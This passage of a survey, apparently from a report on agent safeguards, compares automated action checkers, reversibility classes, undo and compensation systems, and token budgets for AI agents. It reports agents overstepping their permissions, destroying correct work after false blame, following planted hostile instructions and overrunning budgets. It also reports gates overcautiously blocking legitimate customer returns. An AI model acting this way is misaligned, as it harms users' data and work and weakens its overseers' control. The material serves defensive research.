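OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox, and when the agent needs to go beyond it, for example to reach the network, a second agent decides whether to allow the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After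 four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the check | Read-only actions, most edits inside the project, narrow advance approvals | Anything the sandbox and its rules already permit |
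| What the checker receives | User messages, tool calls, standing instructions | User messages, tool calls, tool results, the agent's visible messages |
| Company's own miss rate for overreach | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Miss rate in Yang and colleagues, scope unclear | 54% | 93% |
| Miss rate in Yang and colleagues, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% |
| Trip wire | 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

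The miss rates reported by OpenAI and Anthropic aren't comparable, because OpenAI wrote its test cases and Anthropic collected real ones. OpenAI's figures also date from April, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The November test by Yang and colleagues used a newer version of Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, which approved 78 of 84 forbidden actions.

Part of the reason is that Auto-review weighs permission against likely damage. When the scope was stated, it rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those that it also considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because it judged the action small or reversible. This policy is defensible for preventing disasters, but it would annoy a user who had said which files to leave alone, and it depends on Auto-review correctly judging what is reversible.

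Yang and colleagues also tested whether a checker benefits from reading tool results, which Auto-review receives and auto mode's classifier doesn't. They used the same procedure with several models. Tool results cut misses from 9% to 2% when the scope was explicit, but didn't reduce them when it was unclear (58% without tool results and 62% with them). Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague only helps a checker that also knows colleagues' files are off limits. Anthropic's choice to withhold tool results therefore does little harm while requests stay vague, but will do more as users learn to state what they allow.

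Claude Code and Codex count denials differently, which matters in long sessions. Claude Code's count accumulates toward a limit of 20, so false alarms alone will eventually reach it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a count over the last 50 reviews within one turn, meaning the work that follows a single user message. Codex ends the turn if the denial rate reaches 20%, which should almost never happen in a healthy run.

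Neither check helps when the user has turned it off. After reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often in full access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Careful review for high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its own study found that people miss 86% of dangerous commands. Their review can still help because most of the classifier's known misses concern consent, and users know what they meant to allow. The classifier has to infer, for example, whether "clean up the PR" included overwriting the shared history.

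The experiments suggest that such a review works only if prompts are rare. Even Yan's participants, with just 18 decisions to make, let about 40% of the overreach through. It makes sense to leave routine commands to the classifier and save the user's attention for the few that could do lasting damage. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents because they often offer only constant prompts or an automated reviewer that users barely control. Claude Code's settings partly address this criticism. An "ask" rule forces a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode, and a "deny" rule blocks them in every mode.

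Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews another person's code on his behalf. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright, such as recursive deletes.

Even if prompts are rare, each one has to give the reviewer enough information to judge the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. An engineer would have refused the PocketOS command at once if a prompt had stated that the volume held production data, that deleting it would also delete its backups, and that the deletion would take effect immediately.

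## Deciding which actions can be undone

A permission prompt can only show the user whether an action is recoverable if somebody has worked that out beforehand. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (November 2026) propose five reversibility classes for this. They also provide a registry of classified tools, a program that looks up the class of each call, and a gate that can pause the call before it runs.

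### The five classes

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing | Listing the changes that the next git commit will include | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly as it was | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which another command can remove | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
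| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Sending a document to somebody outside the company | Never act without explicit approval |

By default, the gate requires approval for actions at R2 and above and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent's existing permission rules. The line between R1 and R2 matters most in practice because it determines whether the gate prompts a person.

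An action counts as exactly restorable only if three conditions hold. A full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to write that state back with existing permissions and without anyone else's help. The changed state must not have been seen or acted on by anyone outside.

The deletion of PocketOS's database would have failed the second requirement. A copy existed, but only the hosting company could restore it, so the deletion is R3 at best. Publishing a post fails the third requirement because readers may still remember the post after it is deleted.

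The classes don't measure harm. Emailing a supplier the wrong lunch order is R4 but hardly matters. A refundable payment may be only R2 but can empty an account on the day the rent is due. Operators therefore need separate limits on how much damage an action may do.

A call that the program doesn't recognise gets R4. This may cause an unnecessary prompt, but a class that is too low would let an irreversible action run with no check. The default is practical only while unknown tools are rare, because an agent with dozens of unclassified tools would bring back the constant prompts that users approve out of habit.

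### How one tool can have several classes

Each tool has a base class set by the broadest effect it can have, and rules can lower the class for particular arguments. For example, a call to a file-editing tool is R0 when the preview option is on, because the tool only shows the proposed change. A real edit is R1 if the system has confirmed that it saved a copy of the file. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, when no copy could be saved, the same edit went back to R4 and the gate withheld it.

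A safe rule has to recognise a form of the call that is known to be harmless, not just check that dangerous words are absent. A database command that starts with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that changes data. During the study, an AI assistant suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page, but missed an option that writes the results to a file.

An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page is normally R0, but its address can carry information out of the company. Once the agent has read any data, the gate therefore raises a fetch to R4 unless the operator has approved the destination.

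Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on circumstances that don't appear in the arguments or the history. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved drafts and reopened them. A draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The call to close the tab looks the same each time, so an operator who wants to treat it as R1 has to test the browser and website that the agent uses.

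### How reliable the labels are

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It labels 62% of the tools R0 and 21% R4. AI helped draft the labels, and all of them are still marked as drafts.

MCP already lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into classes and compared them with the registry's classes for 481 tools. The two disagreed on 118 tools, about a quarter, and for 61 of these the disagreement changed whether the gate would require approval. The makers' marks were more cautious for 41 of the 61 and less cautious for 20, including ten tools marked read-only that the registry puts in R4. No combination of marks corresponds to R2, so a maker can't mark an action as reversible for a fee.

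A disagreement doesn't show which label is right. To check the registry itself, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. The test was far from independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

The 51% match rate combines classes with very different results. Sufi agreed with the registry on 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but on only one of 31 in R1. By design, the sample included every tool in R1 and R2, the two smallest classes. Weighting the results by class size gives a match rate of about 74% for the whole registry.

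Separating R0 from R4 is only limited reassurance, because a simple rule requiring confirmation before every write also does this. The classes improve on such a rule mainly by identifying writes that are safe to allow, and the review rejected nearly all of those. Many of the differences arose from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. An operator who knows this for a particular system can use R1, but shouldn't take it from a general list.

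The program also passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so a mistaken rule would have passed too.

### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi next applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from a set of customer-service tasks and a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the harm to a particular action in 29 of them.

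The gate would have paused all 29 of these actions. A simple rule requiring confirmation before every write would have paused 18, and a rule requiring it only for severe actions would have paused nine. The gate would have paused 11 more actions than the simple rule only because it treats web visits as possible leaks. If it treated them as ordinary reading, it would also have paused 18.

These results don't show that the gate would have prevented harm, because the replay only counts the calls at which it would have requested approval. A person might have approved the harmful action, as Anthropic's testers usually did. If the person had refused, the agent might have tried another route, which a replay of a recording can't show. It is also unknown how many of the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't link to an action would have triggered the gate.

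In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have prompted for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. The classes let restorable writes through, which avoided four prompts, but the rule about web visits added 13.

In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, the two rules triggered the same number of prompts in every run, presumably because changing a customer's booking or order is at least R2. There would be fewer prompts only if the work involved many restorable writes, such as edits to files with saved copies, or if compensable actions had a pre-approved budget, which the replay didn't include.

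### Restoring a snapshot can erase later work

Suppose an agent changes the first paragraph of a shared document at 10:00, and a colleague corrects the third at 10:05. At 10:10 somebody notices the agent's mistake and restores the copy saved at 9:59. This undoes the agent's change, but it also erases the colleague's correction.

Waghmare and Sufi tested four versions of a file that a colleague had corrected after an agent edited it. Restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit erased the colleague's correction every time. They also tried restoring the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. This method changed nothing, so the correction survived but so did the agent's mistake. A three-way merge did better. It compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only what the agent changed. When the colleague had edited the same line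 as the agent, the merge also made no change and left the decision to a person.

Undoing a git commit, a saved set of changes, can also go wrong. The usual method is to move the branch back by one commit. If a colleague has committed since the agent did, this removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. The colleague's file stays on the disk but is no longer in the recorded history. The undo also failed during an unfinished merge, when it restored the files but lost the markers git uses to recognize that a merge is under way. The registry's R1 label for git commits therefore needs a condition.

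In SQLite, a small database system, an agent can create a table and later remove it. If a colleague has added a row to the table in the meantime, removing the table destroys that row. A test that compared the database before the table was created with the database after it was removed would still pass, because the row wasn't there at the start. A recovery test therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

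For changes to existing rows, a conditional update can restore the old value while keeping other people's later changes. If an agent changed a price from $10 to $12, for example, the recovery command sets it back to $10 only if it is still $12. In the tests, this restored the old value and kept a colleague's changes to other rows. When somebody had since changed the same row, the command did nothing. The tests used small local files and never had two people writing at once, so they show that the mistakes are possible but not how common they are.

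### Searching for a way back before acting

A registry fixes a tool's class in advance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) instead introduces a gate that looks for a way to reverse a call when the agent proposes it. A domain expert first lists which tool reverses or offsets each state-changing tool, and under what conditions. During the run, the gate rebuilds the current state from the database and the agent's past calls. It then works backwards through the proposed calls, looking for a step that would undo each one.

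Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. In the formulas below, *w* is the author's confidence in the entry and *loss* is the share of value the undo does not recover.

| Kind of undo | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact reversal | *w* |
| Reversal that works only under a condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Offsetting action that loses something | *w* × (1 − *loss*) |
| None, or the effect has left the system | 0 |

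A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. In an invented example, an agent plans to change a passenger's seat and add a refundable bag. The seat change can be reversed exactly, so it scores 1. The bag has a confidence of 0.95 and a 10% cancellation fee, so it scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the gate allows both calls. With a 20% fee, the bag would score 0.76, and the gate would block both calls.

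Kang and colleagues tested six mostly small models on simulated customer service, scoring each task by whether it ended correctly. On airline tasks, the gate raised the average scores of four models by 0.11 to 0.18 points, with Llama 3.1 8B going from 0.29 to 0.47. The two strongest models got worse, and only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain improved. In retail, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The gate had blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers legitimately ask for.

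Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. Kang and colleagues ran a version that accepted only exact reversals. The airline list contains none, so the gate refused almost every change. This version raised one small model's score by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent probably makes so many wrong changes that stopping nearly all of them helps. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

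POLAR's main policy treats an action's irreversibility as a reason to refuse it, which seems wrong for a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes. It seems better to require stronger evidence that the user wants the action when it can't be undone. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the user to confirm, but the surviving records are too incomplete to show how well it works.

An undo step can also become unavailable once the agent acts. POLAR checks its undo steps against the current state and doesn't simulate the state after the call, but a cancelled flight can be rebooked only while seats remain. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this mistake in leading models. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, agents cancelled first, then found that no suitable seat existed and told the user that the rebooking had failed.

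Liu and colleagues gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline or ask about. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In the flight case, a simple remedy is for the harness to require a successful seat search, which changes nothing, before it allows the cancellation.

### Offsetting one action with another

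When an exact reversal is impossible, a second action may offset the first. Database engineers call this compensation, and a saga is a sequence of steps that each have a compensating action. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the idea to language-model agents, using a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne as an example.

The agent books the outbound flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the return flight, in that order. Each booking *T* has a matching cancellation *C*. If the Cologne hotel (*T*₄) turns out to be full, the system runs the cancellations for the completed steps in reverse order:

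*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄ fails, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

SagaLLM cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, because later bookings depend on earlier ones. It keeps the confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the model's history, because the model can't cancel a booking if it loses the confirmation number.

The traveller still has to pay the fees. If these were $20, $40 and $150, the failed attempt would cost $210. It would usually be cheaper to check that every booking is available before paying for any of them, and to start with the one most likely to fail.

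Chang and Geng's experiments test planning, so they provide little evidence about whether compensation works. In one, a delayed flight disrupts a family's Thanksgiving dinner, and Claude 3.7 produces a new schedule that leaves the oven unattended. No experiment cancels a real booking or deals with a cancellation that fails. Some actions, such as sending a confirmation email, have no offsetting action.

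### Holding effects until the task is finished

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation, which reverses completed actions, with delayed release, which holds back actions that can't be reversed. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and tells the agent it is queued. If every reservation succeeds, Atomix sends the email. If the flight reservation fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

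Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, 100 for each of five reasons, such as a failed tool or a timeout.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The percentages don't predict how often a real system would fail, because the researchers tested each of the five situations equally often and compensation leaked in four of them. Two older database techniques also leaked nothing once the researchers connected them to the email tool, but they needed more code for each tool. The mislabelled case is an important warning because delayed release depends on somebody classifying the action correctly,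 which Sufi's review suggests is hard.

Atomix also doesn't check whether an email is right. If the agent books the wrong city and every step succeeds, Atomix still sends the confirmation. A developer can attach a check that runs just before release, when it can cover the whole task. But some actions can't be held that long, such as an email asking a supplier for a price, which the agent has to send before it can continue. When a task ends with several irreversible actions, Atomix has to release them one after another, and a failure halfway leaves some done and some not.

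Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply the same principle to files. The agent works on a shadow copy that looks like the real folder, while messages and other outside effects wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks all the changes together and either applies or discards them. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it was allowed to delete files. A check on the command alone would have found nothing wrong, but the shadow copy showed an unusually large number of deletions, so Cordon discarded them.

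Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows, whereas versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of failure that Cordon is designed to catch, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. On the risky workflows, when a person approved every request, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

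Discarding a shadow copy also cleans up better than git does. After each of 15 failed runs, Cordon left no stray changes and the agent could resume its work. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences because it ignores untracked files, and the agent could never resume. With an added command that deletes untracked files, the agent could resume in 12 of the 15 runs, and changed file permissions caused the remaining failures. Cordon's cleanup doesn't cover tools that bypass it or effects that have already left the outbox.

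### Checkpoints and repeated payments

Many agent products save checkpoints so that a user can rewind the agent after an error. Rewinding does not undo the agent's changes to outside systems, and *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make an error worse.

A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a unique reference number, and the bank transfers the money. The next tool returns a malformed response that crashes the agent, and the harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The checkpoint has no record of the payment, so the agent pays again. Banks prevent accidental repeats by rejecting reference numbers that have already been used, but the agent generates a new one, so Bob receives $1,000 in total.

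In tests with a simulated bank, this happened in all ten runs that returned to a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. Bob causes the crash on purpose in the paper's scenario, but an ordinary fault at the wrong moment would have the same result. Zheng and colleagues also collected reports from users of 12 agent frameworks whose agents had repeated actions, including sending emails twice and charging customers twice.

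Rewinding can also let an agent reuse an approval. If a manager approves one deletion, the agent carries it out, and somebody then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, the agent can use the same approval to delete a different customer's data. This reuse succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

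ACRFence, the proposed remedy, would record every irreversible call in a log kept outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent tried to make the same payment again, ACRFence would return the recorded receipt without contacting the bank. If the recipient had changed, it would block the call until somebody confirmed that the change was intended. Zheng and colleagues hadn't built the system when they published, so nobody knows how often the model would mistake a new payment for an old one.

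The harness can solve part of the problem more simply by creating the reference number itself and storing it outside the checkpoint. A retry then carries the same number, and the bank rejects the retry. This works if the agent repeats the call in the same form, but not if it splits the $500 into two payments the second time.

Later work has begun to repair the problem. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests how five frameworks resume from a checkpoint and supplies a fix for the component that saves checkpoints. Most agents still lack anything similar. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability it found, and the ability to undo outside effects as rarer still.

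### When the agent wrongly believes that it must repair something

A gate on irreversible calls is most useful when the agent is confident and wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, a September 2026 experiment, deliberately created that situation in 365 tasks. In each task, an agent started with correct work and then encountered a message or file that falsely blamed the work for a problem. The agent couldn't access the facts needed to settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

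In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would cut off secure access to the site, but removed it anyway. Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax M2.7. The stronger models often found evidence that their work was correct before they damaged it, so giving an agent better information wouldn't have been enough to prevent the damage.

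The researchers then tried three remedies with two of the models in four different harnesses.

| Remedy | Runs with damage | Runs with a false confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| Written rule to demand evidence first | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Gate on irreversible calls | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| The same gate, switched on by signs of a false confession | 10.8% | 18.5% |

The gate held destructive calls until it got checkable evidence or a second confirmation. This cut damage by about 72%, although the agent still accepted the blame in almost a quarter of runs. The written rule was better at stopping the agent from accepting the blame, but slightly worse at preventing damage. Using both seems sensible because they act at different points, but the experiment tested them separately.

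Damage still occurred in about one run in eight with the gate in place. In those runs, the agent may have satisfied the gate with weak evidence, or done the damage through an edit that the gate didn't treat as irreversible.

The experiment also can't show how much the gate would hinder normal work. The accused work was always correct, so a gate that blocked every change would have scored perfectly, much as refusing nearly everything helped the weak airline agents. In real work, some accusations are true, and some fixes, such as replacing an expired certificate, are urgent. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require a second set of tasks in which the agent had made a mistake.

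## Budgets for steps, money and irreversible harm

A gate checks one action at a time, so it can allow many actions that are each acceptable but disastrous together. A budget limits the total, which can be the number of steps, the money spent or the irreversible loss that a group of agents may risk.

### How long a budget lets a run last

If every step uses at least *c* of a starting budget *B*, and nobody refills the budget, a run can have at most *B*/*c* steps, rounded down. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proves this for agents. After *N* steps the run has used at least *N* × *c*, which can't exceed *B*, so *N* can't exceed *B*/*c*. With a budget of $20 and a minimum price of $0.05 per step, the run ends within 400 steps, whatever the model outputs.

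Free steps break this guarantee. If the harness charges for model calls but not for retries after a network error, a run stuck retrying spends none of its $20 and can continue forever. Prices that shrink towards zero cause the same problem. If the first step costs $10 and each later step costs half as much as the one before, the total never reaches $20. The simplest remedy is to count every pass through the loop as one unit of a separate step budget, even if it costs no money.

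Refills, such as the automatic top-ups described earlier, extend the run. Three refills of $5 raise the maximum to 700 steps, and unlimited refills remove the maximum. An hourly allowance limits how fast the agent can spend, but the run can still last indefinitely.

### Charging before the call

The guarantee also assumes that a run can't overspend, but a run that makes model calls can, because the harness learns how many tokens a call used only after the call finishes. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) explains that a limit checked between calls can prevent the next call but can't stop the current one from exceeding the budget. In one of the paper's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

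The harness can avoid this by reserving the most a call could use before making it. Suppose an agent has used 30,000 of its 40,000 tokens, the next prompt contains 6,000 and the harness caps the reply at 3,000. The harness reserves 9,000 tokens and makes the call. If the reply takes only 1,000, the harness counts 7,000 as used and releases the other 2,000. The agent has now used 37,000 tokens, so a next prompt of 7,000 wouldn't fit, and the harness ends the run without making the call.

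*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a Python library for controlling agents, limits the length of each reply to the tokens left in the budget. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer that runs agents, reserves the maximum that each model call could use, and charges that maximum if it can't establish what the call used. The accounts may be settled after an action has taken effect, and discovering an accounting error then can't undo the action.

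### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent can often start other agents to do part of its work. If a parent agent has a limit of 100,000 tokens and starts three child agents, each with the same limit, the four can use 400,000 tokens between them. To keep the total at 100,000, the parent has to give its children shares of its own budget.

Ye and Tan propose a contract for each agent that specifies its inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and termination conditions. A parent agent that delegates work issues a contract to each child, and the children's budgets together can't exceed the parent's. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% and dividing the rest equally, by expected difficulty, or by request from each child.

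For example, a parent agent with 100,000 tokens might hold back 10,000 and divide the rest among a researcher, an analyst and a writer in the ratio 3:2:1, giving them 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the researcher finishes after 30,000 tokens, its unused 15,000 joins the reserve, and the other two can draw on the resulting 25,000 if they run short.

The parent's own spending is easy to forget. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, include it in their condition for a safe division:

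parent's own cost + sum of the children's budgets ≤ parent's budget

The condition has to hold for every resource and at every level of delegation. The proof starts with agents that have no children, each of which uses at most its own budget. One level up, a parent and its children together use at most the parent's own share plus the children's budgets, and the condition keeps that total within the parent's budget. Repeating the argument up to the first agent shows that the whole group stays within the original budget. A program can check the division before any agent starts if each parent's own share is fixed in advance.

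The paper's worked example shows how the parent can be left out. The last row of this table gives the parent's budget minus the children's budgets.

| | Rounds | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Child A | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Child B | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Child C | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
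| Left for the parent | 0 | 0 | 340,000 | 90 | 0 | 1 |

The children's budgets fit within the parent's, but the parent has no rounds left to use its 340,000 tokens. If the parent takes one round to read the children's results, the group could use 31 rounds on a budget of 30.

The proof also relies on each agent staying within its own budget, which the published algorithm doesn't fully ensure. An agent's loop continues until its recorded use reaches the limit. This works for rounds, because each round adds exactly one to the count, but an agent that has used 99,000 of 100,000 tokens can still start a round that uses 6,000 more.

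When costs vary unpredictably, Talluri and colleagues guarantee only that the average stays within the budget, and they give an upper bound on the chance of a large overrun. For 50 rounds of up to 6,000 tokens each, the bound on the chance of spending double a 100,000-token budget is below one in 60,000. But the bound allows a 10% overrun in up to 89% of runs, so an operator who needs a firm limit should reserve the maximum cost of each call.

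Ordinary programming errors can break the rule too. *Concordat* subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's, but an early version accepted negative amounts. A parent with 50,000 tokens that gave a child −20,000 would have ended up with 70,000. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version.

*Agent libOS* instead charges each cost to the agent that incurred it and to every agent above it. A parent agent could then allocate its children more than it has without breaking the overall limit, but one child might have to stop because the others have already spent the shared money.

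Ye and Tan tested their rule with three agents researching 50 topics and found no violations. However, they checked the budgets the parent handed out, not the tokens the agents used, so the agent in this experiment that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 didn't count as a violation.

### How well agents estimate their own costs

Operators would need fewer cutoffs if an agent could recognise that it was about to run out of budget and stop by itself. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could do this in four kinds of work: solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that require web searches, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

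Each agent first worked without a budget while the researchers recorded every step. They then replayed the recording to the same model, one turn at a time. At each turn, they gave the model its usage so far and prompted it either to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to output that it could no longer finish within the budget. They could compare each estimate with the actual usage because the run was already complete. Collecting the estimates during the replay also kept them from using tokens meant for the task.

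In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high, and the weaker models were more optimistic. In failed runs, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would have saved little.

The verdicts were still useful. Stopping each run at the first verdict of "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings don't account for the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every turn. The policy would also have missed 42% of GPT-5.2 Instant's failed runs (91 of 215) and 63% of Claude Opus 4.7's (107 of 169).

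Training improves a model's predictions of whether a run will succeed more than its estimates of what the run will cost. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on the puzzle, and its accuracy at predicting success rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its cost ranges contained the actual cost only 47% of the time, even after a second stage of training. Wider ranges contained it more often but were too vague to plan with.

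### Telling an agent what remains

A harness can also keep count itself and show the agent the result. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a component called Budget Tracker adds a note after each tool result, stating how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard search questions:

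| Limit on calls to each tool | Budget Tracker | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as it had with a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. But it cost about 31% more than with a limit of 10 and no tracker. The tracker seems to have helped the agent use more of its allowance, which is valuable but won't reduce costs unless the operator also lowers the limit.

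*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) reported a larger experiment that found no such benefit. A small coding model repaired faulty programs, submitting a complete program at each attempt. In the main comparison, the limit was 1,532 tokens, or roughly two attempts. The experiment varied whether the prompt stated the limit and whether the harness enforced it. One condition added an unrelated sentence of similar length as a placebo.

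| Limit enforced | Sentence added to the prompt | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | The limit | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | Unrelated | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | The limit | 57.9% | 609 |

When the prompt stated the token limit but nothing enforced it, the agent used six times the stated amount. When the harness enforced the limit, stating it raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points compared with adding no sentence. An unrelated placebo sentence raised the rate by 7.2 points, so the agent gained nothing from the information itself. Updating the agent on its remaining tokens at every turn didn't help noticeably either.

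Liu and colleagues did not test a placebo, so some of the tracker's benefit could have come from adding any text at all. The tasks may also explain the difference. A search agent with ten searches can choose which leads to follow, whereas an agent with two repair attempts has little to plan.

Agents can learn to follow a budget to some extent. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before training, a 9-billion-parameter model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training that penalised overspending improved compliance substantially, and this carried over to budgets and tasks the model hadn't trained on. None of the training methods produced perfect compliance. Agents trained with the method that generally kept them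 within budget most reliably also solved fewer tasks than those trained with several other methods, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

### What an enforced cutoff costs

Given these results, the operator needs a cutoff outside the model. A cutoff is reliable because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimates or cooperation, but it also ends some runs that would have succeeded. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, enforcing the limit cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but the agent solved 20 fewer tasks per hundred. Without the limit, each additional solution took about 47,000 tokens. That is a lot for a practice exercise but trivial for fixing a fault that is keeping a shop offline.

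Ye and Tan report a better tradeoff. They had two agents, one writing code and one reviewing it, work on 70 problems with and without limits. The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the number of problems solved fell from 42 to 37. That drop could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a real loss. The token limit was 50,000, well above average use even without limits, so most of the reduction probably came from capping rounds at three instead of six, or from the budget information in the prompt.

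Raising a limit doesn't always help a failing agent succeed. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents used up a stated budget of 5 million tokens before the harness stopped them. With the cutoff turned off, some agents improved substantially, but many of the weak solutions had causes unrelated to the budget. An operator can find out whether failures caused by the limit are more common than other failures by letting a sample of stopped runs continue and counting how many succeed.

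*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets. The cases show that the problem recurs across products, but not how common it is. Hard token limits cap the bill for model calls but do much less to limit how an agent spends a company's money, because a model call that costs a few cents can place an order for $50,000.

### A shared limit on irreversible loss

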